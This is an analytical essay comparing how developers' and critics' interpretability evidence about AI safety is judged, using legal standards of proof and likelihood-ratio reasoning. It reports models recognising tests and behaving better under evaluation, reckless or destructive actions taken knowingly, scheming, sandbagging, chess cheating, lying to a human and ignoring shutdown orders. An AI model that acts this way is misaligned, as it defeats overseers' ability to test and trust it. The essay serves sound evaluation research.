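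Publicly funded audits, by contrast, can produce evidence that no single person could. Michigan used a program called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims, and the people it wrongly accused had no way to measure its errors across all claimants. The state's auditor general reviewed 22,000 cases and found an error rate of 93 percent. Cen and colleagues report that a federal appeals court then relied on this figure when it considered whether the state had treated claimants fairly.

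A developer's own board is the least open of these decision-makers. It hears from employees who built the model and want to release it, and the company pays for nearly all the evidence. SB 53 gives certain safety employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. Large developers must share those reports with their directors every quarter, but outside critics have no such channel.

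Risinger could count how judges treated prosecutors' experts because courts had published their opinions. A board that rejected every outside warning and accepted every internal assurance would leave no comparable record, unless the company chose to publish one.

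## Is interpretability evidence already judged unevenly?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often decision-makers accept safety claims and risk claims based on interpretability evidence. Risinger had hundreds of rulings to compare, but for AI there are only individual cases. The six below, from 2025 and 2026, cannot show how common any kind of treatment is.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) provides the closest thing to a count. It reviews work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It lists six core sources for "mechanistic" evidence, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and more than two dozen for behavioural tests. But it classifies the evidence people offer or propose, and does not record whether anyone found it convincing.

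Both developer claims below come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and publishes long accounts of what its researchers find inside them. If a developer publishes nothing about its models' internals, critics have no claims to dispute, so these cases are a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

### What Anthropic found inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to find out whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. Models rarely do anything harmful after writing that they are being evaluated. Researchers can discard runs with such statements, but a model might also react to signs of a test without mentioning them. Its test results would then look better than its behaviour in ordinary use.

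The researchers began with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many "features" that each tend to respond to one kind of content. They compared an early version of the model with the finished one on scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. On several of these scenarios, the ten features that had strengthened most included ones they labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". As a control, they ran the same comparison on ordinary documents, where the features barely changed, and on random chat questions, where the features that strengthened were mostly tracking the format of a chat.

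The feature labels are less reliable than the measurements. An automated system wrote most of them, but the researchers replaced the labels of the features that interested them most. The same top-ten lists include features for word fragments and for colons in data files, so someone who expects to find test awareness can pick out the features that fit and ignore the rest. Labels written by people who did not know the hypothesis would be stronger evidence.

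Next came an experiment. Let h be the model's activations at some point in a text, and v the direction in those activations that corresponds to a feature. The researchers could weaken the feature by replacing h with

h − c·v

where c sets how hard they push. They did this at every point in the text and watched what the model did. In one scenario, it had to build a content filter and could see real users' data marked "Do Not Use". Sonnet 4.5 normally left the data alone. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature weakened, it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. In another scenario, a mine was poisoning the water of nearby villages. The unaltered model called the situation a test and refused to take part, while the altered one kept production going.

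Weakening these features tended to increase misconduct across many such scenarios, mostly by making the model more willing to go along with harmful requests. But the rate of misconduct never rose above that of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic concluded that test awareness explained some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over them.

The researchers also checked whether the features mattered when nobody interfered with them. They ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of 100 tempting prompts. In runs where the model did not mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad slightly better than chance. Anthropic stresses that this performance was "quite weak".

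A weak classifier is of little help in judging any one run. Suppose the features read high in 55 percent of the well-behaved runs and 45 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 55 ÷ 45, or about 1.2, so a high reading would raise the probability of good behaviour from 50 percent to only 55 percent. The researchers also repeated the analysis using only the prompts. All ten runs on a prompt then shared the same activations, so the sample had 100 distinct readings rather than 1,000.

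The most important safety claim in this part of the card is that Anthropic found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception. None of the features that changed during training related to deception or secrecy. The researchers rightly call these experiments "far from airtight". They looked for changes, so they could have missed a deception feature that was already strong in the early version and stayed strong. They also don't report how often the search misses deception, which they could estimate by running it on models deliberately trained to deceive.

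Anthropic released the model and described it as "very likely" one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. It based that judgement on the whole assessment, which was mostly behavioural. It also recommended examining a model's internals as a standard part of safety testing before release.

### A developer's warning about its own model

In June 2026, Anthropic made a risk claim about its own model, Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. According to the system card, interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them.

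This claim could be wrong because of a false alarm rather than a miss. A feature that responds to wrongdoing might become active simply because the conversation is about breaking rules, without affecting what the model does. Anthropic partly addressed this problem for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. In *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on that model, hugobowne explains that the researchers estimated how much each feature had influenced the model's output. The features had labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Even if such a feature influenced the output, its label could still be wrong, because a feature that responds to stories about guilt isn't necessarily a sign that the model feels guilty.

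Anthropic released Mythos 5 despite the warning. It judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview, and better than that of all Anthropic's other earlier models. Developers publish system cards for models they release, so a warning from inside a model that was strong enough to stop a release might never appear in one. The release of Mythos 5 is therefore weak evidence that developers give such warnings little weight. Counts of appeals miss many excluded prosecution experts because of the same selection effect.

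In its other cards, Anthropic also reports signs of test awareness and judges their effects to be modest. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the company's report that weakening features related to test awareness in that model modestly increased some kinds of misconduct. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might be more willing to assist misuse in ordinary conditions than in tests, or the features might help it recognise misuse anywhere, in which case they would protect real users too. thezvi replies that testing which explanation is right should not be very difficult.

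He also reports that weakening the features made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness. If the same was true of Sonnet 4.5, the altered model may still have been reacting to signs of a test, so the comparison with older models is less reassuring than it seems.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, again with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. Readers can't tell from the cards alone whether these repeated judgements are correct or come from a company that finds it easy to believe good news about its products.

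There is some evidence against simple leniency. In a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 card that Willison reproduces, Anthropic declined to report full results from a set of misconduct tests, although they were probably flattering, because the model had so often recognised them as tests. In September 2026, Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. That uncertainty came from how its models had behaved, not from a new finding about their internals.

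### How outsiders read the same evidence

Several outsiders drew different conclusions from the findings about Sonnet 4.5 in the same system card. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* treated the internal evidence as a warning. It compared relying on the model to admit that it recognises a test with relying on students to report their own cheating, and concluded that Sonnet 4.5 "appeared to learn how to recognize when it was being set up".

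This claim is stronger than the measurements support. Anthropic thought the model could probably recognise tests near the start of this stage of training, and that the recognition had since become more prominent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had also found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good compared with earlier models at identifying tests when asked to.

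Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more cautious. Dataconomy's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 flags its own AI safety tests* (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Fortune (2025) reported that the model often understood when it was being tested, and that this could affect its safety.

The blogger thezvi, who later wrote about Opus 4.6, largely accepted the safety claim for Sonnet 4.5. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thezvi argues that the model also improved in tests where it had too little context to know it was being tested, because a real user could easily have presented it with the same situation. This is a good argument, but it relies on behaviour and does not strengthen the interpretability evidence.

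Another outsider disputed the later safety claims for Claude Opus 4.8. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that monitoring the model's written reasoning misses anything the model leaves unwritten, and that Anthropic underestimated the model's awareness of being tested. Most of the evaluators were models from the same family, so they could agree with one another because they shared blind spots. The critic claims that some verdicts are "more confident than the methods warrant", but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

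Outsiders have also argued that risk claims are too confident. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of whether models "scheme", or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The twelve researchers, all from the UK AI Security Institute, concluded that the methods were too weak to support strong claims either way. Their review mostly concerns behaviour, but of these cases it comes closest to an outside rebuttal of a risk claim.

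The table compares six of these claims.

| Claim | Basis | Error rates and controls | Who could repeat it | Outside scrutiny | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception in Sonnet 4.5 | Features and experiments on them | No miss rate; several controls | Anthropic | Outside groups tested behaviour | Release |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 is aware that some of its actions are transgressive | Analyses of the model's internals | No error rate stated with the claim | Anthropic | None stated with the claim | Release, with the warning published |
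| Transformer: Sonnet 4.5 appeared to learn to spot tests | Anthropic's results | No new measurements | Anyone can check the reasoning, only Anthropic the measurements | Public readers | No known decision |
| *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*: some safety verdicts are too confident | Anthropic's system card | No new measurements | Same as above | Public readers | No known decision |
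| thezvi: Sonnet 4.5 really did improve | Anthropic's behavioural results | Compares tests with more and less context | Same as above | Public readers | No known decision |
| Summerfield and colleagues: studies have not shown that models scheme | Published studies, mostly of behaviour | Criticises missing controls in those studies | Anyone with the studies | Colleagues commented on the manuscript | No known decision |

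Only Anthropic measured anything inside these models. Outsiders could question its reasoning, but they could not rerun the search for deception, try other features or check the labels against the activations. A regulator can't treat critics' interpretability evidence unfairly if they have none to submit. In this respect the cases resemble the early challenges to bite-mark evidence, which rarely required a judge to decide whether the method was reliable.

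Outsiders can do this work on open models, whose internals anyone can download, but results from one model may not hold for another. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, notes that researchers routinely develop interpretability tools on small models, then apply them to much larger ones.

These cases do not show a consistent bias. Anthropic published both reassuring and troubling findings, and outsiders criticised claims of both kinds. But the only known decisions were the developer's own. No regulator or court had to choose between a developer's interpretability evidence and a critic's, so we can only predict how one would choose.

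### Why developers might get an easier hearing

Developers have more access and money than their critics, and regulators may be used to developers' tests. Commercial pressure could also help developers, since a company committee that rejects a safety claim may have to delay the company's product.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that much of the available evidence about AI is biased because companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause.

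They also quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down possible dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. This gives developers a reason not to look inside their models. If a probe finds signs of deception, it leaves a record that an injured plaintiff could use, and a company can avoid creating that record by never running the probe. Anthropic's published warnings show that developers don't always act on this incentive, but nobody can tell how many tests companies have chosen not to run.

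The people who judge the evidence may have ties to the industry too. Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. They also cite a study that found most academic computer scientists had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Honest reviewers from this community could still share a developer's assumptions about what makes a good test.

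Casper and colleagues mainly object to the demand for strong evidence before governments regulate. Tobacco companies used that demand to delay action on smoking, and other industries did the same over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The paper criticises *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit to highly restrictive measures. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the seventeen had industry ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name those affiliations.

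Undisclosed ties are a good reason to check an argument more carefully, but they don't refute it. The two groups also disagree less than this dispute suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors called for evaluations, incident reports and monitoring. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone rules about what developers may do with their systems, but they want governments to act now on rules about how developers work and what they must document. They compare this to food regulation, where a government may need strong evidence to ban an ingredient but much less to require an ingredient label.

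A documentation rule could also let critics see evidence that only the developer holds without having to justify the request. If every developer had to report its probes' miss rates, critics could see those rates without first proving danger.

Casper and colleagues make a strong case that companies shape what evidence exists, but they offer much less evidence about how people judge it. The history of tobacco shows that an industry can delay regulation by disputing the science, but not that an AI regulator would prefer a developer's probe to an equally good one from a critic.

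### Why alarming claims might get an easier hearing

People could also be too easily convinced that a model is dangerous. Missing a real danger might be catastrophic, so a cautious official may accept weak evidence of one. Officials may also distrust anything a company says about its own product. A model that plots against its makers is also more newsworthy than one that doesn't.

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. They did not work out how often such combinations would appear by chance. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to teach language to a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded Nim's sessions, analysed them systematically and found that the trainers had been unconsciously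 prompting the signs. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming also relies too much on anecdotes. In one famous example, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test designed to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, which could not browse the web.

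Other studies lacked a useful comparison. One study of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms, instructed the model to answer certain questions wrongly and found that it did, which shows that models follow instructions. In a study of chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 percent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence of cheating. But the study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, which a model may make because it plays chess badly.

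They suspect that sinister stories make ordinary behaviour look worse. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down may sometimes ignore the shutdown order, and people read this as a wish to survive. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

The paper also suggests that researchers might overlook such problems because most of the studies came from a small, overlapping group of authors who were already worried about advanced AI. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed as evidence of scheming had yet been formally peer reviewed. This is a reason for caution, but it does not prove the findings wrong. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) marks which of its sources have been peer reviewed and warns readers not to assume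 that the others are less reliable.

Some researchers argue that scheming by AI systems could be so dangerous that people should accept weaker evidence of it. Summerfield and colleagues reject this because it encourages researchers to see what they fear and because exaggerated claims could discredit the whole field. Their objection is persuasive as a point about judging evidence. A government may still act on weak evidence if the possible harm is great, but it should not call that evidence strong.

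Some of their criticisms apply to interpretability as well. One study concluded that models know when they are being tested because the models could identify transcripts of tests. The critics object that a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Anthropic's experiments on Sonnet 4.5 partly answer this objection, because weakening the features changed what the model did. But the effect doesn't prove that "awareness" is the right word for what the researchers weakened, and the claim about Mythos 5 has the same problem.

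Summerfield and colleagues wrote in July 2025, before the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic cited in 2026, so they did not assess evidence about current models. They also studied people who make risk claims rather than those who act on them. They mention lurid press coverage and interest from policymakers, but they don't show that any official accepted a weak risk claim after rejecting an equally weak safety claim.

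Both predictions can be correct, because different audiences judge the evidence. A company committee might too readily believe that its model is safe, while a newspaper might too readily believe that the model is dangerous.

### How to measure the bias

One way to check for a double standard is to reverse a claim and see whether the criticism still applies. Šekrst does this with chatbots' statements about whether they are conscious. She examined small open models at several stages of training and the texts used to train them. Denials of consciousness were almost absent from the large body of general text used first, but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. A denial is therefore evidence of what the developers put in those dialogues, not of what the model is like inside.

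Sceptics, among whom Šekrst includes herself, had long dismissed chatbots' claims to be conscious as products of training. She now argues that trained denials are "no more admissible than trained affirmations". Her argument concerns what models say rather than interpretability, but it clearly shows critics applying a sound objection to only one side.

To find out whether decision-makers also judge interpretability evidence unevenly, researchers would need pairs of equally strong claims that point in opposite directions. Suppose a probe flags 80 percent of lies and 20 percent of honest answers. A flag is four times as likely if the model is lying (80 percent versus 20 percent), and no flag is four times as likely if it is honest (also 80 percent versus 20 percent). A decision-maker who trusts one of these results more than the other is judging the evidence unevenly.

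Most pairs would not be so evenly matched. If a probe flags 50 percent of lies and 1 percent of honest answers, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of lying, while the absence of a flag has a ratio of only about 2 (99 ÷ 50) in favour of honesty. Someone who gives more weight to a flag than to the absence of one is reading this probe correctly. Researchers who ignored error rates would wrongly conclude that this person was biased towards risk claims.

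Researchers could start by collecting every claim based on interpretability evidence from a fixed period, using search terms published in advance. They would also fix a coding sheet before reading the claims, so that they could not adjust the questions to suit the answers. The sheet would record what the researchers behind each claim measured, which error rates and controls they reported, who had access to the model, who paid for the work and whether the testers were free to publish unfavourable results. Medical researchers can rate the quality of evidence with an established system called GRADE. AI has no equally accepted equivalent, so the study would have to test whether two coders using the sheet gave the same claim similar scores.

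The coders should not know who made each claim. Someone would have to remove the names of companies and models, and rewrite passages that revealed which conclusion the claim supported. Experts might still recognise a famous result, so the coders should also guess the source of each claim. If they guess right much more often than chance, the study is not properly blind.

A second team would record what decision-makers did with each claim, such as accepting it, asking for more tests or ignoring it. Let p be the probability that they accept a claim. A simple model is

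log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁D + b₂S + b₃DS + cQ

where D is 1 if a developer made the claim and 0 if an outsider did, S is 1 for a safety claim and 0 for a risk claim, and Q is the blind quality score. If b₁ is positive, developers' risk claims do better than equally good risk claims from outsiders. If b₂ is positive, outsiders' safety claims do better than their risk claims. A positive b₃ means that safety claims from developers get an extra advantage, which is what one would expect if commercial pressure influenced the decision.

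The study would need many more than six claims. If decision-makers accepted 60 percent of developers' claims and 40 percent of outsiders' claims of the same quality, the study would need about 95 claims from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting an extra advantage of 20 percentage points for developers' safety claims would take about 750 claims in all, spread evenly over the four combinations of source and claim type. A count of published claims would also miss warnings that a company rejected in private.

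An experiment could avoid both problems. Researchers could write four versions of one realistic probe result, changing only who reported it and whether it pointed to safety or danger. They would give each regulator, auditor or member of a company safety committee one version at random and ask whether it was reliable enough to act on. The evidence would be equally strong in all four versions, so any consistent difference in the answers would have to come from the source or direction of the claim. The main weakness is that people who know they are in a study may be more careful than they are at work, much as Sonnet 4.5 may have behaved better when it recognised a test.

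## When is it right to ask more of one side's evidence?

A regulator who acts on a critic's probe result but not on a developer's isn't necessarily biased. The critic's result may prove more, or the developer may want a decision that needs more proof. To tell these cases from a double standard, one has to ask three separate questions about a piece of evidence:

- Reliability: does the method work well enough, for this use, to be worth considering?
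- Strength: how far should this particular result change anyone's mind about the claim?
- Required proof: how probable must the claim be before someone acts on it?

Rule 702 is mainly about reliability, which depends on how the evidence is used. Risinger reads *Kumho Tire* as requiring judges to assess a method's reliability for the "task at hand", not its average dependability across a field. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011) describes a related requirement called "fit", under which the expert's theory needs a valid scientific connection to the question in the case. A probe might reliably detect lies that researchers instructed a model to tell, but not lies the model produces without instructions. A judge who admitted the probe for the first use and excluded it for the second would be applying the same standard both times.

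The double standard in courts is that they rule differently on the reliability of the same method used for the same purpose. Handwriting analysis is the best-documented example. The prosecution's higher standard of proof can't excuse this difference, because it concerns how strong the proof must be, which is a reason to be harder on prosecutors, not easier. Dioso-Villa quotes Margaret Berger, who made a similar point in 2005.

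### How error rates can favour either side

In a hypothetical example, researchers ask a model whether it tampered with safety test results, and it says no. Other evidence suggests a 10 percent chance that this answer is a lie. The researchers run a probe that flags 80 percent of deceptive answers and 1 percent of honest ones, and nobody disputes those rates.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule for updating a probability in terms of odds:

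odds after the result = likelihood ratio × odds before the result

The odds of a lie start at 10 to 90, or about 0.11. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.01 = 80, which raises the odds to about 8.9, a probability of about 90 percent. Without a flag, the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.2, which lowers the probability to about 2.2 percent.

A regulator will allow the release only if the probability of a lie is below 1 percent. If the probe flags the answer, a critic has strong evidence for a claim of risk. If it doesn't, the developer has good evidence of honesty, but not enough to meet the regulator's threshold. The regulator has treated the probe as equally reliable in both cases.

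A different probe reverses the advantage. The second probe in the table catches nearly every lie but raises many false alarms.

| | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among deceptive answers | 80% | 99% |
| Flags among honest answers | 1% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 80 | about 5 |
| Probability of a lie after a flag | about 90% | about 35% |
| Likelihood ratio of no flag | about 0.2 | about 0.01 |
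| Probability of a lie after no flag | about 2.2% | about 0.14% |

With 1,000 such answers, 100 of them lies, the second probe would flag 99 lies and 180 honest answers, so most of its flags would be false alarms. But it would miss only one lie, so the regulator would be satisfied when it didn't flag an answer. The difference between the probes comes entirely from their error rates, and would be the same if the critic reported the missing flag and the developer reported the flag.

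People often misread such rates. Since the first probe flags only 1 percent of honest answers, a critic might wrongly conclude that a flagged answer is 99 percent certain to be a lie. The encyclopedia calls this the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the chance that an honest answer is flagged with the chance that a flagged answer is honest.

The developer could strengthen its case with a second probe. If that probe had the same error rates and also raised no flag, the probability of a lie would fall to about 0.45 percent, but only if the two probes make their mistakes independently. At the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died, a paediatrician put the chance of one such natural death at 1 in 8,543. He squared that figure to get 1 in 73 million for both, although a shared genetic or environmental cause could have made the second death much more likely. The jury convicted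 her, and an appeal court later reversed the verdict. Two probes trained on the same examples could also share a cause of error and miss the same lies.

The starting probability also matters. If the first probe raises no flag, someone who starts at 2 percent ends at about 0.4 percent and would allow the release, while someone who starts at 50 percent ends at about 17 percent. They can disagree about the model even if they agree completely about the probe. A regulator could start with a low probability simply because it likes the developer, so it should have to say what its starting figure is based on.

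### What each mistake costs

The 1 percent limit has to come from somewhere. One way to set it is to compare the cost of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, R, with the cost of wrongly holding back a safe one, H. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the regulator should hold it back when

p ÷ (1 − p) > H ÷ R

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90 percent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be in a civil case, the threshold is 50 percent.

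Suppose that the model in the example is dangerous if it lied about tampering, and that a wrongful release does 99 units of harm and a wrongful delay does 1. The regulator should then hold the model back whenever p is above 1 percent. If the first probe raises no flag, the expected harm is 0.022 × 99, or about 2.2, from releasing the model and about 1 from holding it back, so the regulator should wait. If the second probe raises no flag, the expected harm from release is only about 0.14, so the regulator should allow it.

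Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows that many legal standards can be expressed as a minimum strength of evidence. In this example, release would require a result at least eleven times as probable from an honest answer as from a lie. Silence from the first probe is only about five times as probable, while silence from the second is 80 times as probable.

Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* compares legal decisions with medical ones. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient considers how likely the disease is, how much treatment would help a sick patient, and how much it would harm a healthy one. Courts are less flexible. Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that they apply the same standard of proof to war crimes and petty theft.

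The simple rule also leaves out the benefits of correct decisions, and nobody can measure R for a harm that has never happened. The rule can help show where people disagree about how bad each kind of error would be, but it is less useful for settling the disagreement.

### Should safety claims or risk claims face the higher standard?

The main reason to ask more of safety claims is that a bad release can be harder to undo than a delay. A developer can release a delayed model later, but nobody can recall the copies once the public has downloaded it. The developer is also usually best able to supply more evidence. And a general safety claim covers more ground than a risk claim. A thousand honest answers don't show that a model will never lie, but a single confirmed lie is enough to show that it sometimes does.

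But delays also hurt people, such as patients who would have benefited from a better diagnosis, and those people are harder to identify. The cost rule can also block any release if someone imagines a large enough disaster. If R is a million times H, the probability of danger has to be below about one in a million. If that probability starts at 10 percent, a probe would have to miss fewer than about one lie in 110,000 to bring it low enough. To show that, researchers would need to test the probe on more than 300,000 known lies without a miss. A regulator who demands this has in effect banned the model while appearing to invite evidence. That is a good reason to make regulators state and defend their estimates of R and H, but not to treat the two mistakes as equal.

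One argument for asking more of claims that would halt or restrict a model is that plaintiffs and prosecutors have to prove their case before taking a defendant's money or liberty. An official who wants to stop a company from selling its product should arguably have to do the same. Another argument is that false alarms are easy to collect. A critic who runs the first probe on 10,000 honest answers will get about 100 false alarms, and could publish the most worrying ones.

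A company that has to delay releasing a model has less to lose than a defendant facing prison, and the people a dangerous model might harm never agreed to take the risk. A critic who runs a deception probe on many answers will collect false alarms, which makes each flag weaker evidence. The regulator can account for this by asking how many answers the critic tested. If the probe wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, then 100 flags in 10,000 answers are about what we would expect from an honest model, so they are no evidence of deception. If the regulator instead demanded more proof from every critic, it would also turn away one who ran the probe once, on the answer that mattered.

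How much proof a risk claim needs should depend on what the critic wants the regulator to do. A flag from the second probe means there is a 35 percent chance that the model lied. That is ample reason for a two-week delay to run more tests, since the delay would do little harm, but it doesn't justify announcing that the model lied. It also wouldn't justify a permanent ban if banning a safe model would do as much harm as releasing a dangerous one. The case for asking more of the safety claim is stronger when the decision is about the general release of a model that could cause a catastrophe. None of this justifies calling the same probe reliable for one party and unreliable for the other.

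### Should the accused face a lower bar?

Some scholars want to relax the reliability check for one side in criminal cases. Dwyer (2007), in *(Why) Are Civil and Criminal Expert Evidence Different?*, says one might expect judges to enforce evidence rules most strictly against prosecutors, give the accused more leeway and treat civil parties equally. She notes that the severity of the consequences doesn't always decide how strict the rules are. The British tribunal that hears asylum cases admits any relevant evidence, although a person wrongly deported might face torture.

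Braafladt (2026), in *The Constitutional Demand for Evidentiary Asymmetry to Protect the Accused*, argues for giving defence evidence more leeway. The U.S. Constitution gives accused people rights that prosecutors don't have, including a right to present a defence. In *Chambers v. Mississippi* (1973), a state rule had stopped a defendant from challenging his own witness with that witness's earlier confession to the crime. The Supreme Court held that applying the rule to him was unconstitutional. Braafladt thinks excluding defence experts under Rule 702 can violate the same right. She also discusses a broader 1998 proposal by the law professor Katherine Goldwasser that judges stop excluding defence evidence as unreliable, or at least do so less often.

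The same weak evidence can matter more to the accused than to the prosecutor. Suppose a jury will convict only if it puts the probability of guilt above 90 percent, and it puts that probability at 95 percent after hearing the prosecution. A defence expert then offers a result that is three times as probable if the defendant is innocent as if the defendant is guilty. This lowers the probability of guilt to about 86 percent, so the jury should acquit. If the judge excludes the expert, the probability stays at 95 percent and the jury would still convict, despite the high standard of proof. Equally weak evidence from a prosecutor could move a jury from 50 percent to only 75 percent, which is not enough to convict.

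This supports letting the accused present evidence from weak methods, but not from worthless ones. A result that is equally probable whether the defendant is guilty or innocent should leave the jury's estimate of guilt at 95 percent, and can change the verdict only by misleading the jury. Braafladt responds to the worry about misleading jurors by arguing that they can judge experts for themselves, especially when both sides call one. That is optimistic, since judges screen experts because jurors may be unable to do this. She also concedes that Goldwasser's proposal could take a lot of court time.

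Braafladt prefers narrower changes to the rules. One would exempt defence experts from the requirement that their testimony help the jury, which judges have used to exclude psychologists who study eyewitness mistakes. Rule 404 offers a precedent, since it generally bars evidence about a person's character but makes exceptions for the accused. The committee responsible for that rule explained that the accused, whose liberty is at stake, may need a "counterweight" to the government's resources.

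In *People v. Kowalski* (2012), Michigan's highest court reasoned that holding a Daubert hearing is enough to show that a judge did not exclude a defence expert arbitrarily. Braafladt rightly objects that a judge with wide discretion can hold a hearing and still decide arbitrarily. But she also claims that judges hold defence experts to a higher standard, and that claim depends on Risinger's totals, which can't establish it by themselves.

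Another option is to be stricter with prosecutors' evidence. This avoids admitting doubtful defence evidence, but doesn't help a defendant whose expert the judge has excluded. Jabbar (2010), in *Overcoming Daubert's Shortcomings in Criminal Trials*, proposes a presumption against forensic evidence, which prosecutors could overcome only with a "clear and convincing" showing that the evidence is valid.

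The risk of sending an innocent person to prison can justify asking more of the prosecution's evidence than of the defendant's. That reason applies when prosecutors charge someone on the strength of an AI system's output, but not when a developer seeks approval for a model, because nobody goes to prison if the release is delayed.

### Does a conflict of interest justify closer checking?

Judges appear to notice some conflicts of interest more than others. Dwyer suggests that they expect experts hired by civil parties, especially plaintiffs, to be biased, but may see prosecution experts as impartial servants of the state. Working for the state also creates a conflict. Braafladt quotes Koehler, Mnookin and Saks, who warn that laboratories beholden to the police might avoid research that doesn't suit them. Examiners can also be biased without any financial interest. Dwyer says this might happen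 if the police tell an examiner whom they suspect, or if a second examiner learns that the first found a match.

A conflict of interest is a good reason to check evidence more closely, because it makes some errors, such as selective reporting, more likely. A developer might try five probes, each with the first probe's error rates, and report only one that raised no flag. If the answer is a lie, the chance that at least one of the five misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, if their errors are independent. If the answer is honest, at least one is practically certain to raise no flag. The likelihood ratio of the reported result is therefore about 0.67 instead of 0.2, and the probability of a lie falls only to about 7 percent instead of 2.2 percent.

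Critics can do this too. If a critic tries five probes and reports a single flag, the probability of a lie rises to about 69 percent, not 90 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some scholars would likewise lower the probability of guilt or liability when the evidence for it is one-sided or incomplete.

The regulator should therefore ask anyone with a stake in the result to list every probe they tried and say whether they chose the cut-off before seeing the results. This includes campaigners who raise money by warning about AI. The regulator should check these people's evidence more closely but hold it to the same standard. If a developer's list shows that it ran one probe and reported it, the regulator should give the result the same weight as it would give anyone else's.

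### Changing only the name

Dwyer describes a dispute between two parties, A and B. A's expert relies on well-respected science, while B's expert departs from it but seems convincing. Her first reaction is to side with B's expert, and she would do so more readily if B were a "David" facing a "Goliath". Then she imagines that B is a multinational corporation and A is poor and vulnerable. She suspects that she would now see B's expert as a "mercenary charlatan" rather than a maverick genius, although the evidence is the same.

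Anyone can test a ruling by asking whether it would change if only the party's name were different and the method, its use, its error rates and the consequences of the decision stayed the same. If it would, the decision-maker is judging the party rather than the evidence.

Judges can learn something relevant from a name, such as a laboratory's record of mistakes. Jabbar wants them to rely mainly on the error rate of the laboratory that did the work. This is compatible with the test as long as a laboratory with a 2 percent error rate gets the same treatment whoever runs it. Extra leeway for the accused can also pass, because replacing an accused person with a prosecutor changes the consequences of a mistake as well as the name, and every accused person would get the same leeway.

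The regulator who acts when the first probe raises a flag, but does not rely on the absence of one, passes the test because swapping the developer and the critic would not change either decision. A regulator fails if it accepts the developer's clean result but dismisses the critic's flag from the same probe because nobody has validated the method. If the two sides use different probes and both are reliable, the regulator should consider both. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) similarly cautions judges not to prefer one valid scientific theory over another.

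Decision-makers will find it hard to apply the test honestly to themselves. A judge who excludes a plaintiff's handwriting examiner can always say that the prosecution's examiner last year was better qualified, and may believe it. The result is more trustworthy if someone else removes or swaps the names before the judge reads the expert's report.

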